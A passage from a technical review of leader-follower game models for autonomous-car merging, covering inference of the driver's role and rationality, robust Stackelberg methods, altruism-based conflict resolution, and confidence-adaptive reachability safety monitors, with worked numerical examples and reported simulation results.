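3. It compares the predicted motion with a noisy measurement of the real motion and gives more weight to the particles that came closest.
4. It adds up the weights of the particles that name each driver as leader.

Each step in the driving tests lasts a twentieth of a second, so a 2% chance of switching leaders per step means one switch every 2.5 seconds on average. The chance is the same whatever the cars are doing. Khan and Fridovich-Keil consider this suitable when leadership depends on something like distraction, which comes and goes, and they let users substitute a better rule. The filter must also be given both drivers' reward functions beforehand.

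In a test of 100 runs on a pursuit game between a "shepherd" and a "sheep", with the shepherd as the true leader, the filter favoured the sheep at first. It identified the shepherd with high probability between about 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, and after 4.5 seconds it was undecided. It was wrong early on because it predicted only 1.5 seconds ahead, and over so short a time the predicted paths were nearly straight whichever player was assumed to lead. Towards the end the players were barely moving, so noise hid the differences between the two predictions. A merge lasts only a few seconds, so a similar delay could take up much of the time in which knowing the leader is useful.

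The driving tests had no true leader because Khan and Fridovich-Keil chose the cars' paths, so they could only compare the filter's output with what people would expect from right of way. In a merge, the filter identified the leader as the car that was ahead and went first. In an overtaking test, it first identified the front car as the leader, then shifted towards the car behind as that car pulled out and passed. The front car held a constant speed with no control inputs throughout, so it never responded to the other car, yet its probability of being the leader was high at the start and low at the end.

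The filter is also far from running in real time. Each step took 0.027 seconds of computing per particle in the overtaking test and about a second per particle in the merge. With 100 particles processed one after another, that comes to roughly 2.7 seconds per step for overtaking and 102 seconds for merging. Khan and Fridovich-Keil expect to reach real time by processing particles in parallel and speeding up the game solver.

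A constant chance of switching leaves out the most obvious reason for a driver to change role, which is that the other car won't give way. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, include this reason in their model of the human driver. The driver watches the robot car, estimates its role with the same Bayesian update that the forced-merge planner uses, and tends to take the opposite role, such as follower if the robot car seems to be the leader. In the version they simulate, a driver already in the opposite role keeps it, and any other driver switches with probability p_a. The driver never adapts if p_a is 0, and adapts at the first opportunity if p_a is 1.

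The planner looks five seconds ahead and divides that time into two parts. It assumes that the human driver keeps one role through the first part, then chooses again based on what the robot car has done so far. With two possible roles in each part, the planner evaluates four possible sequences of roles. This gives the robot car a new way to influence people, because driving like a leader in the first part may turn a human leader into a follower in the second.

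Each time the robot car replans, it assumes that the human driver starts with no opinion about the robot car's role, although a real driver would remember the last few seconds. He and colleagues chose the values of p_a themselves. They leave tests with people to future work, but they do simulate a robot car that misjudges p_a.

A further difficulty arises if both drivers adapt. Suppose both begin as leaders and recognise each other as leaders at the same moment. If each driver's probability of switching, p_a, is 1, both become followers and each waits for the other. Some unpredictability can help. If p_a is 0.5, exactly one of them switches half the time, which resolves the conflict.

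### How rational the driver is

Even with the right role, the prediction depends on how closely the driver sticks to the best response. Most planners of this kind use the Boltzmann rule, which is the noisy-driver formula that Sadigh and colleagues used to learn rewards, with each reward multiplied by a number β. For a human follower,

P(b | a) = exp(β H(a, b)) / Σ exp(β H(a, b′))

where the sum runs over every action b′ open to the driver. The rationality parameter β says how strongly the driver favours high-reward actions. At 0 the driver picks at random, and as β grows the driver approaches a perfect best response.

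In the merging table, a human driver who faces a moving robot car scores 2 for yielding and −20 for going. The table below shows how β affects this driver and the robot car's average score for each choice.

| β | Human yields if the robot goes | Robot's average score for going | Robot's average score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −8.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 75% | −1.99 | 1.54 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 1.61 | 1.57 |
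| 1 | almost 100% | 4.00 | 1.95 |

The robot car should wait when β is 0.05 and go when β is 1, even though everything else in the game is the same, including the driver's role, preferences and best response. The two choices are equally good when β is just under 0.10.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the product β × H unchanged, so every probability stays the same. A driver with β = 0.05 and a crash score of −20 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.005 and a crash score of −200, provided that the other scores have also grown tenfold. Researchers can estimate the product from recorded driving, but not β and H separately. For the same reason, a β of 1 may describe very different drivers in two researchers' planners.

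*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. The robot estimates β continuously by comparing its predictions with what the person does. A low value may mean that the person is behaving erratically, or heading sensibly towards a goal the model doesn't include. In the tests, planners with a fixed β did about as well as the adaptive one when the model explained the person's motion. Adapting β gave safer and more efficient paths when the person had an unmodelled goal or was avoiding an unmodelled obstacle. However, the model assumes that people move independently of the robot, so it has no leader or follower.

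### Estimating role and rationality together

Tian and colleagues combine the two estimates. Their filter considers both roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), which makes six hypotheses. It looks at the last two seconds of driving and updates all six at once:

new P(role, β) ∝ P(observed driving | role, β) × old P(role, β)

If the human is a follower, the filter computes the likelihood with the Boltzmann rule above, using the path the robot car actually drove. If the human is a leader, the filter scores each path the human could have taken by assuming the robot car best-responds to it.

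If β is low enough, the role stops mattering, because leaders and followers both drive at random. Tian and colleagues therefore read a low β under both roles as a sign that the model doesn't fit the driver. The filter doesn't show why. The driver may be drunk or making room for a cyclist the robot car hasn't seen, or the designer may have written the wrong rewards.

An invented example shows why this third possibility matters. The human driver swerves, which has a likelihood of 0.01 for a leader, 0.02 for a follower and 0.2 for a driver who picks at random from five manoeuvres. If all hypotheses start with equal probability, a filter with only the leader and follower hypotheses gives "follower" 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%, although a follower would almost never swerve. A filter that also includes "random" gives 87% for random, 9% for follower and 4% for leader.

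The Gaussian update in the forced-merge planner has the same weakness, and it gets worse as the driving becomes more unusual. When a driver exactly matched the leader's prediction, the odds on "leader" were multiplied by 4.5. If the driver instead accelerates hard and ends up two standard deviations above that prediction, the follower's prediction is 3.73 standard deviations away, and the odds are multiplied by about 144. The planner then favors "leader" far more strongly, even though the leader model has predicted this driver less well.

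Tian and colleagues average the predictions of all six hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability, and discard very unlikely manoeuvres. A safety monitor then guards against the remaining manoeuvres, so the robot car can drive closer to a human driver whose behaviour fits the game than to one whose behaviour doesn't.

### What the estimate can miss

Tian and colleagues use only three values of β because the update has to be fast, and report that a small set works well in their experiments. The filter can represent a driver who falls between two of the values by mixing hypotheses, but it can't represent one who falls outside their range. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) notes that discrete values can also make the predicted actions jump when β changes.

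The lowest β also has to be low enough for the rewards in use. With the rewards in the merging table, a follower with β = 0.1 still yields to a moving robot car 90% of the time, which is far from random. A driver who yields only 75% of the time is more erratic than a follower under any of the three hypotheses. The same β also has different effects in different roles, because a follower loses 22 points by making a mistake and a leader loses only 2. A human leader in that table gets 4 by going and 2 by yielding, so at β = 0.1 the leader goes only 55% of the time, which is nearly random.

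A driver could take infinitely many paths. The quadratic approximation used elsewhere to handle this fails when the human is the leader, because scoring each path also requires solving the robot car's problem. Tian and colleagues instead generate a limited set of paths from simple acceleration and steering curves. Even the most random driver in the model can then follow only those paths. If none of them includes braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, the filter can't warn of an emergency stop.

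The probability that the Boltzmann rule gives a path also depends on which other paths are on the list. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the rule to Luce's choice axiom, a theory from mathematical psychology about choosing between distinct options, but many paths are nearly the same. If a person likes going left and going right equally, the rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths that also go right lowers the probability of left to 0.25, although the person's preferences have not changed.

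Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people, who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which reduces the weight of a path when many others resemble it, predicted 47.5%. This was closer to the observed share and not statistically significantly different from it, but the second group had only 37 people and the task did not involve driving.

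The effect can change the robot car's decision in the merging table. At β = 0.05, the human driver yields to a moving robot car 75% of the time, and the robot car should wait. Suppose the programmer lists three slightly different ways of braking, each with the same scores as yielding, but only one way of going. The rule now predicts that the driver yields 90% of the time. The robot car's average score is 1.60 for going and 1.28 for waiting, so it goes. Weighting the three similar paths as one would bring the prediction back to 75%.

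A distracted driver is even harder to identify, because distraction can look like a rational choice. Someone reading a message may hold a constant speed, and so does a leader who expects the robot car to yield. Suppose a random driver keeps speed half the time, and the filter starts with equal probabilities for leader, follower and random. After five observations of constant speed, it assigns 95% to leader and 5% to random. The random hypothesis, which made the swerve detectable, doesn't help here. The filter can distinguish a distracted driver from an attentive leader only if the situation reaches a point where the leader would do something else.

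Mistaking a driver who hasn't looked up for a leader does little harm while the robot car is still choosing whether to go first, since it yields to leaders anyway. The mistake becomes dangerous near the end of the ramp, where the forced-merge planner is designed on the assumption that even leaders will slow down. The inattentive driver will not slow down, and the robot car may already be moving into the lane by the time the filter can distinguish that driver from a leader.

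## What theory says when the other driver is misjudged

The merging table shows how reliable the planner's prediction that a human driver will yield has to be. Suppose the driver yields to a moving robot car with probability q, and takes the gap whenever the robot car waits. Going earns the robot car 4q − 20(1 − q) on average, or 24q − 20. Waiting earns 2. Going is right only if q is above 11/12, or about 92%. (With a driver who follows the Boltzmann rule the threshold is about 90%, because such a driver sometimes fails to take the gap, which makes waiting worth less.)

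A planner that assigns probability 1 to the driver yielding will go first, with a predicted payoff of 4. If q is really 0.8, its average payoff is −0.8, which is 2.8 less than it would get by waiting. The loss from a wrong decision is 24 times the distance between q and the threshold of 11/12, so it is small when q is close to the threshold. The loss can reach 22 points if the planner goes in front of a driver who never yields, but it is at most 2 if the planner waits when it should have gone.

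The threshold depends mainly on the crash penalty. If a crash scores −C, the robot car should go only if q is above (C + 2)/(C + 4), which allows a failure rate of up to 2/(C + 4). This limit is 22% for a crash score of −5, 8% for −20, 1% for −200 and 0.1% for −2,000. Most people would accept far more than ten short delays to avoid a crash, so the smaller limits are the realistic ones, but they are hard to verify. Even if every driver so far has yielded, an engineer needs 35 encounters to be 95% confident that q is above 11/12, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is above 99.9%.

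### A follower who may misread the move

A driver who is willing to follow may still not see clearly what the robot car is doing. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) explains the argument with a game based on two competing firms. Each player picks S (the Stackelberg outcome) or C (the Cournot outcome), and the follower chooses after seeing a signal of the leader's choice. The leader's score is listed first.

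| | Follower picks S | Follower picks C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks S** | (4.80, 2.40) | (1.60, 0.80) |
| **Leader picks C** | (6.40, 3.20) | (3.20, 4.80) |

The follower always wants to match the leader. With a perfect signal, the leader picks S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, a follower who is certain the leader will pick S treats a C signal as an error and still picks S. The leader can then earn 6.40 by switching to C, so both picking S is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without random choices, both pick C and the leader earns 3.20, as if they had chosen simultaneously.

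Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader picks S with probability 1 − ε. The leader picks C just often enough that a C signal is as likely to be true as false, which gives the follower a reason to use the signal. The leader's average payoff is then about 4.78 with 1% noise and 4.60 with 10%.

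Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. With 1% noise, 13 leaders picked S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number picking S rose from 7 to 14. Play therefore moved towards the Stackelberg outcome with experience, although with 10% noise most leaders initially gave up their advantage.

Observing the leader can also be costly for the follower. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observation has a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest choose the precision of a costly signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

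Noise does less damage in the merging game than in the game above, where C gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does, so the leader always gains by switching to it. A merging robot car gains nothing by switching, because going is already its best response to a driver who yields. Bagwell proved that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous one, and the merging game has two, one with each car going first. The robot car going first is therefore still an equilibrium, but moving first no longer guarantees that outcome. A driver convinced that robot cars always give way may mistake the start of a merge for drifting, or may not check the mirror.

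A driver who trusts what they see is easier to analyse. If this driver misreads the robot car's move with probability ε, the robot car's expected payoff is 4 − 24ε for going and 2 − ε for waiting, so it should go only if ε is below 2/23, or about 9%. With a 1% chance of misreading, the payoff is 3.76 for going and 1.99 for waiting. With a 10% chance, it is 1.60 for going and 1.90 for waiting.

### Followers who are only roughly rational

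A driver who sees the move correctly may still choose a reply slightly worse than the best one. The Boltzmann rule gives every reply a probability. Robust methods avoid having to estimate those probabilities by planning for the worst reply within some margin. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action that scores less than δ below the best one:

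BR_δ(a) = { b : H(a, b) > max H(a, b′) − δ }

For each of its options, the leader finds the reply in this set that is worst for the leader, then chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Pita and colleagues proposed a close variant in 2010 for followers with limited rationality and few observations. Gan and colleagues object that this variant may have no solution and that computing one can take exponential time.

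Their own version has a solution for every positive δ. Under a mild condition on the game, when δ is small, the leader's loss relative to the ordinary Stackelberg solution is also at most proportional to δ. This holds whether the follower falls short because of a perception error, poor reasoning or a preference the leader has misjudged.

In the merging table, a driver who fails to yield to a moving robot car loses 22 points. The robust planner therefore goes first when the margin δ is 22 or less, as the ordinary planner does, and waits when δ is larger. A margin of 22 or less doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone, and a larger one stops the robot car from ever going first.

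The method is more useful when the driver is nearly indifferent. Suppose the gap is wider, and the driver scores squeezing past at 1.5 and yielding at 2. If the robot car goes and the driver squeezes past, the robot car has to brake hard at the end of the ramp, for a score of −5. An ordinary planner predicts that the driver will yield, so it goes. A robust planner with δ = 1 considers both replies and waits, because going could score −5 and waiting scores 2.

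Gan and colleagues also prove that even approximating the robust solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every large game. The result applies to leaders that can randomise over their actions, whereas a planner choosing one path from a fixed list can check each path against each reply.

With several followers, the leader also has to predict how they will respond to one another. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) criticises the standard assumption that the followers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader. A single follower who is indifferent between two options might reasonably choose the one that helps the leader, but two drivers in the target lane, each hoping the other will open a gap, have no such reason to settle on the outcome that helps the robot car.

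### Followers who learn from past encounters

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower who has to infer the leader's strategy from its past actions. This strategy is a fixed set of probabilities, such as how often a car's software stops for pedestrians. In the paper's example, an automated car meets the same pedestrian repeatedly, and the two choose simultaneously each time.

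| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| **Car proceeds** | (2, 0) | (-8, 1) |

If the car stops with probability p, waiting earns the pedestrian 2p on average and crossing earns 1, so a pedestrian who knows p waits if p is above 0.5. The car's best strategy is to stop just over half the time, which keeps the pedestrian waiting and earns the car almost 1 per encounter.

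A pedestrian who has seen the car only once will estimate p as either 0 or 1. If the car proceeded, the pedestrian expects it to proceed again and crosses. The car therefore averages about −1.5 in the second encounter. A car that always stops earns only 0, but the pedestrian knows what to expect after one encounter. Karabag and colleagues define the inferability gap as the difference between the leader's score when the follower knows its strategy and its score when the follower has to learn it. They prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k after k observations, and that it disappears as the leader's strategy becomes predictable.

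The guarantee can be slow to take effect. If each player has two actions, scores are scaled to span 1, and the leader plays each action half the time, the bound for a Boltzmann follower is β/(2√k), where k is the number of encounters the follower has seen. With β = 100, the bound stays above 1 until k reaches 2,500, and until then it is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound.

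They also asked 24 people to drive through a simulated junction with similar rewards, meeting each of two automated cars 15 times. In theory, if drivers knew the stopping probability, a car that stopped 60% of the time would earn more than one that stopped 75% or 90% of the time. In the experiment, it earned less than both, and its average was negative, so always stopping would have been better. Cars that stopped less than half the time did better than the theory predicted, probably because people tended to stop anyway.

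In the merging table, the leader has no reason to randomise, because always going earns 4 if the human driver knows what to expect. But a robot car's decisions can look random even when they aren't. It may go in one merge and wait in the next because of a small difference in measured speed that the driver can't see.

### Two drivers acting on incompatible roles

Noise and imperfect rationality can cause trouble even when both drivers agree on who leads. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) studies conflict, which it defines as a disagreement over roles that leads the two players to different pure equilibria, as when both act as leaders.

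Geary and colleagues simulated a lane change with two cars that started up to 6.9 metres apart lengthwise. Each car knew the other's exact position and planned four seconds ahead. The manoeuvre took 6.25 seconds on average when the lane-changing car led and the other followed, and 4.87 seconds with the roles reversed. The average was 9.89 seconds when both led and 10.0 when both followed. These last two averages mostly reflect failures, because each run stopped at ten seconds and failed runs were assigned that maximum. Two leaders almost always failed to finish safely, and two followers failed because each kept accommodating the other. Even when one car led and the other followed, the lane-changing car could hit the other if it started behind and tried to merge ahead.

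Their remedy is to change the rewards so that both players reach the same equilibrium whoever leads. Each driver i has an altruism coefficient α_i between 0 and 1, and scores an outcome as

r_i\* = (1 − α_i) r_i + α_i r_j

where r_i is the driver's own reward and r_j is the other driver's. In the merging table, a driver with a coefficient below 0.5 prefers to go first, and one above 0.5 prefers to let the other go. Two drivers below 0.5 both go, and two above 0.5 both wait.

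The Area of Conflict is the share of all possible pairs of coefficients that lead to conflict. It is 1 for the unmodified game and 0.5 with this rule. Geary and colleagues then propose "augmented altruism", in which each driver also accounts for the other's altruism:

r_i\* = [(1 − α_i) r_i + α_i (1 − α_j) r_j] / (1 − α_i α_j)

This lowers the Area of Conflict to 0.386 when the two drivers have equal stakes in going first. It no longer gives the lowest value when one driver has more than about three times as much at stake as the other.

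With equal stakes, the augmented formula produces fewer conflicts than the simpler rule, but they are of the worse kind: both drivers go in 38.6% of cases, and they never both wait. Under the simpler rule, both go in 25% of cases and both wait in another 25%. The Area of Conflict doesn't capture this difference because it treats a standstill and a crash as equally bad. If the coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot car's average score from the merging table is about −3.3 under the simpler rule and −5.9 under the augmented one. Under the augmented formula, two drivers with the same coefficient both go, even if it is 0.9, because each discounts the other's wish to go according to how willing the other is to give way.

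Geary and colleagues also assume that each driver knows both coefficients and both sets of rewards. On the road, the robot car would have to estimate the human driver's coefficient, and the human would have to guess the one the software uses.

An experiment with 11 people in a simple driving simulator tested part of the idea. Participants merged behind the automated car when they believed it was more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they believed it was less aggressive. The car used the same passive controller every time, so the difference came from what participants believed about it. This supports a model in which people consider the other driver's attitude, but it doesn't show that they combine it with their own according to the formula.

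### When a wrong model leads to a lower cost

A wrong model of the follower doesn't always leave the leader worse off. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader that starts with one belief about how the follower responds, then replans partway through with an updated belief. The follower always plays its true best response to the leader's current plan.

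In their worked example, both players want to keep a number x close to zero, and it grows by 70% at each step unless they push it down:

x_{t+1} = 1.7x_t + 1.4u_t + 0.5v_t

Here u is the leader's push and v is the follower's. Each player's penalty grows with its own effort and with the distance of x from zero. The game lasts five steps, and the leader replans after three. The leader's model greatly underestimates the follower's penalty for effort.

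The leader expects plenty of help, so it announces a plan with little effort of its own. Its first push is 2.28, compared with 4.6 under the true model. The follower responds by pushing harder, with a first push of 13.43 instead of 7.53. After three steps, the leader replans and does more than it had announced, but the follower has already done extra work by then.

The table gives the leader's total cost. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues report the two exact figures, and the approximate ones follow from their equations.

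| Leader's model | Keeps its first plan | Replans after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| True throughout | about 1,646 | 1,493.9 |
| Wrong throughout | about 1,919 | 1,390.6 |
| Wrong, then corrected | not applicable | about 1,382 |

If the leader keeps its first plan, it cannot do better with a wrong model than with the true one, because the true model gives the best possible plan against the real follower. Replanning removes this guarantee. The follower's early actions responded to later moves that the leader never made, so the wrong model worked as an accidental bluff. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best later.

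Feedback games, in which players respond only to the current situation, avoid time inconsistency, but the leader can still do better with a wrong model of the follower than with the true one. This is because the leader chooses its rule for each step while taking its own later rules as fixed, so it can miss a better combination of rules. In an eight-step example, the leader had a score it tries to minimize of 347.2 with the true model and 299.4 with a wrong one.

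None of this justifies giving a robot car a wrong model on purpose, because an engineer would need the true model to know in advance which error helps. Across 1,000 simulated collision-avoidance games, the true model came closest to the lowest cost on average, and wrong models usually led to much higher costs. A leader that updated its beliefs during the game also did nearly as well as possible. Even when an error helps, it lowers only the leader's cost. In traffic, the equivalent bluff would be to make a human driver brake hard for a manoeuvre that the robot car then changes, and the driver might not brake.

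### Two cars a few seconds apart

The assumption that best fits a merge is that an attentive driver doesn't want to crash. It does little to predict what the driver will do when they could squeeze past, and it gives no protection against a driver who isn't looking. The usual model of noise doesn't fit an inattentive driver either. It assumes that each new signal has an independent chance of being right, but someone looking at a phone misses every signal until they look up.

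The assumption that the leader commits to its plan is only partly realistic. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared falls half a metre behind its planned position after half a second, and 18 metres behind after three seconds. The human driver can therefore be fairly sure where the robot car will be in half a second, but has little time to respond. Three seconds is long enough for the driver to respond and for the robot car to abandon the merge. The robot car is closest to a true leader once it is partly in the lane, which is also when a wrong prediction is hardest to correct.

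A human driver usually meets a given robot car on a ramp only once, so the driver can't learn that car's strategy over repeated merges. The driver may instead rely on what they have seen other robot cars do, which makes inferability more relevant to a company's whole fleet than to a single merge. A turn signal doesn't establish which car leads, because it signals a lane change but not whether the robot car will wait if the human driver keeps going.

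## Simulated drivers who are noisy or play no game

Choosing the right role doesn't protect a robot car from a driver who isn't playing the game. One remedy is to keep the planner unchanged and add a safety monitor, a separate layer that takes over when a collision is about to become unavoidable. Tian and colleagues designed a monitor that gives the planner more freedom when the human driver behaves as the leader-follower game predicts, and less when the driver doesn't. They tested it in simulation with a driver who plays the game well, one who plays it badly and one who ignores the robot car.

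### Guarding against the worst driver

The monitor has to identify situations that are too dangerous to leave to the planner. Reachability analysis finds them by treating the encounter as a zero-sum game (one player's gain is always the other's loss) in which the human driver tries to cause a collision and the robot car tries to prevent it. Few real drivers try to hit anyone, but a robot car that can escape a driver who does can also escape one who is careless or asleep.

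The result is the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the robot car cannot be sure of avoiding a collision. (Its technical name is a backward reachable tube.) Let ℓ(x) be a number that is positive while the cars are apart and zero or negative once they collide. Let V_k(x) be the lowest value that ℓ reaches over the next k time steps if both players do their best. V_0 is ℓ itself, and each further step follows from the one before:

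V_k(x) = min { ℓ(x), max_a min_b V_{k−1}(f(x, a, b)) }

Here a is the robot car's control for one step, b is the human driver's, and f gives the next state. The unsafe set is every x for which V is zero or less. The robot car chooses first and the human driver responds, so this is also a leader-follower game, but the follower's goal is the exact opposite of the leader's.

Tian and colleagues solve a continuous-time version with a two-second horizon. Five numbers describe the two cars: their relative position along and across the road, their relative heading, and the speed of each.

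An invented example with one lane and no steering illustrates the result. The robot car has just merged at 20 metres per second, and the human driver behind it is travelling at 22. The robot car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and the human driver at up to 4. If both accelerate as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by 2t + t² metres in t seconds, which is 8 metres in two seconds. Every gap of 8 metres or less is therefore in the unsafe set. The monitor leaves the planner unrestricted while the gap is larger, but at 8 metres it takes over and applies the robot car's best defence, which here is full acceleration.

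Switching abruptly between two controllers, as this monitor does, can make the driving rough. In experiments in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), a human-driven car swerved straight into the robot car's path. A controller designed to intervene as little as possible still completed the weaving manoeuvre fairly smoothly, while a switching controller swerved more violently off the road.

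### Why the full monitor intervenes too often

In the example, the planner may select a gap of 6 metres because the human driver is already braking to make room. The monitor blocks this because the driver could still accelerate hard. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulated merges, the human driver was a cooperative follower, but the monitor first forced an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre and then made the robot car abandon the merge.

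*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the same problem and says that worst-case assumptions can badly hinder normal driving. Its method sorts driving into modes, such as turning left or right, and guards only against the actions that belong to the predicted mode. In simulations of a T-intersection and an eight-way roundabout, this "largely" avoided collisions between two cars. Tian and colleagues object that the method relies on its predictions without checking them. If a prediction is wrong, the method guards against the wrong actions and cannot detect the error.

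### Narrowing what the driver might do

Their own monitor keeps the pursuit game but limits the human driver to controls that the leader-follower model considers reasonably likely. It repeats these steps as the cars move:

1. Update the probabilities of the driver's role and rationality parameter β, using the filter with two roles and three values of β.
2. Give each candidate path for the human driver a probability, averaged over those six hypotheses and conditional on the robot car's own plan.
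3. Discard every path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. Find the lowest and highest acceleration, and the lowest and highest turning rate, at any moment on any remaining path.
5. Look up the unsafe set for those limits in a bank of sets computed beforehand.

The fourth step is deliberately loose. If the driver accelerates hard only at the end of one remaining path, the monitor guards against hard acceleration throughout. Tian and colleagues accept the extra caution because people may carry out a manoeuvre slightly differently from the model.

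The next table continues the invented example. It assumes that the driver behind the robot car is certainly a follower and has five possible accelerations, each with an invented score. Each of the last three columns gives the probabilities of the five accelerations for one value of β.

| Driver's acceleration (m/s²) | Score | β = 20 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | almost 0% | 26.8% | 28.9% |
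| −1.5 | 2 | almost 100% | 72.7% | 32.0% |
| 0 | −3 | almost 0% | 0.5% | 19.4% |
| +2 | −8 | almost 0% | 0.003% | 11.8% |
| +4 | −12 | almost 0% | 0.00006% | 7.9% |
| **Highest acceleration kept** | | −1.5 | 0 | +4 |
| **Largest unsafe gap** | | 0.6 m | 1 m | 8 m |

With β at 1, the monitor discards both positive accelerations, and the unsafe gap shrinks from 8 metres to 1. With β at 0.1, all five options stay above the threshold, so the monitor again uses the worst case.

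The filter usually divides its probability among several hypotheses, and even a small probability of β = 0.1 keeps the bounds wide. In this example, hard acceleration stays on the list until the probability of β = 0.1 falls below about 1.3%. If the three values of β start out equally likely, the unsafe gap drops to 1 metre only after the driver eases off at 1.5 metres per second squared in four successive observations. If the driver then holds speed in the fifth, the probability of β = 0.1 rises from 0.8% to 60%, and the unsafe gap returns to 8 metres.

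The monitor therefore relaxes slowly and tightens quickly, as it should. It tightens less reliably when the role is also uncertain, because the filter may wrongly infer that a driver who holds speed is a leader and leave β high.

The threshold of 0.001 also has to suit the number of candidate paths. If 2,000 paths were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0005, and the monitor would discard all of them just when the driver is least predictable.

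### Results with three simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated merges into a roundabout and lane changes on a highway, with 20 interactions in each test. One simulated driver played the Stackelberg game rationally, another played it with noise, and a third kept its controls constant, as a distracted person might. Because the planner always treats the other driver as a follower, it may well push in front of one who is not going to yield.

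In the table, the override rate is how often the monitor took control from the planner. The reward gain is the percentage by which the robot car's reward rose when the adaptive monitor replaced the full, worst-case one.

| Road and driver | Overrides, full monitor | Overrides, adaptive monitor | Reward gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75 ± 4.03 |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26 ± 3.96 |
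| Roundabout, constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06 ± 0.19 |
| Highway, rational | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26 ± 6.16 |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83 ± 4.22 |
| Highway, constant controls | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |

None of these runs ended in a collision under either monitor. With a rational driver, the adaptive monitor intervened 80% less often in the roundabout and about two thirds less often on the highway. Noise reduced this benefit but didn't eliminate it. When the driver's controls were constant, the two monitors behaved almost identically, so the filter must have detected that the game didn't fit and widened the bounds again.

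The unit of the override rate is unclear. Tian and colleagues define it as an average number of time steps, but they describe the first roundabout result as about 20% fewer activations. That matches the difference between 23.3 and 4.7 only if both are percentages of driving time. The proportional reductions are the same either way if the runs are equally long.

Overrides also rose for the full monitor as the driver became less cooperative, although its unsafe set is the same for every driver. The number of overrides therefore depends on both the size of the set and how close the planner brings the cars to its edge. A planner that expects every driver to yield will often bring the cars close to that edge when the driver doesn't yield.

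Twenty runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Pooling all 40 runs with constant controls lowers this bound only to about 7%. The rational and noisy drivers play the game that the monitor assumes, so they are easy cases for it. A driver who plays a similar game with different preferences, such as a liking for very small gaps, would be a harder test than either. The results aren't broken down by role, so they don't show how much the adaptive monitor helps with a driver who leads.

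### Removing the confidence check or the game

Tian and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter. They first removed β, so that the monitor still estimated the driver's role but otherwise relied fully on the game. In the roundabout with the constant-control driver, the collision rate was 25, which they discuss as a percentage. The override rate was 11.3, compared with 41.7 for the complete method. The bounds were too narrow to include what the driver was doing, so the monitor failed to override the planner when it should have.

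If this test also had 20 runs, there were five collisions, and the true rate could be between about 9% and 49%. Even so, the difference from the complete method, which had no collisions in 20 runs, is unlikely to be chance. The complete method's average reward was only 9.18% higher than that of the version that crashed, so the reward gains in the table may be a poor measure of good driving.

They then kept β but removed the game, so the monitor predicted the human driver as if the robot car were not there. In tests with the rational game-playing driver, this version had no collisions, but its override rate was 24.7, slightly above the full monitor's 23.3. The complete method's reward was 29.18% higher. A driver who brakes to let the robot car in looks irrational under a model that leaves the robot car out. The filter therefore lowered its confidence when the driver was being helpful, and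 the bounds returned to the worst case.

### Confidence without a game

The idea of interpreting β as confidence came from a model in which the person plays no game. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, a small flying robot shares a room with a person who walks to a goal and ignores it. The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, rather than solving a pursuit game.

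The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter, with β either adaptive or fixed at 0.05 or 10. The benefit of adapting β depended on what the robot's model had left out. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the quadcopter with adaptive β kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When they walked to a goal missing from the robot's model, it kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds faster.

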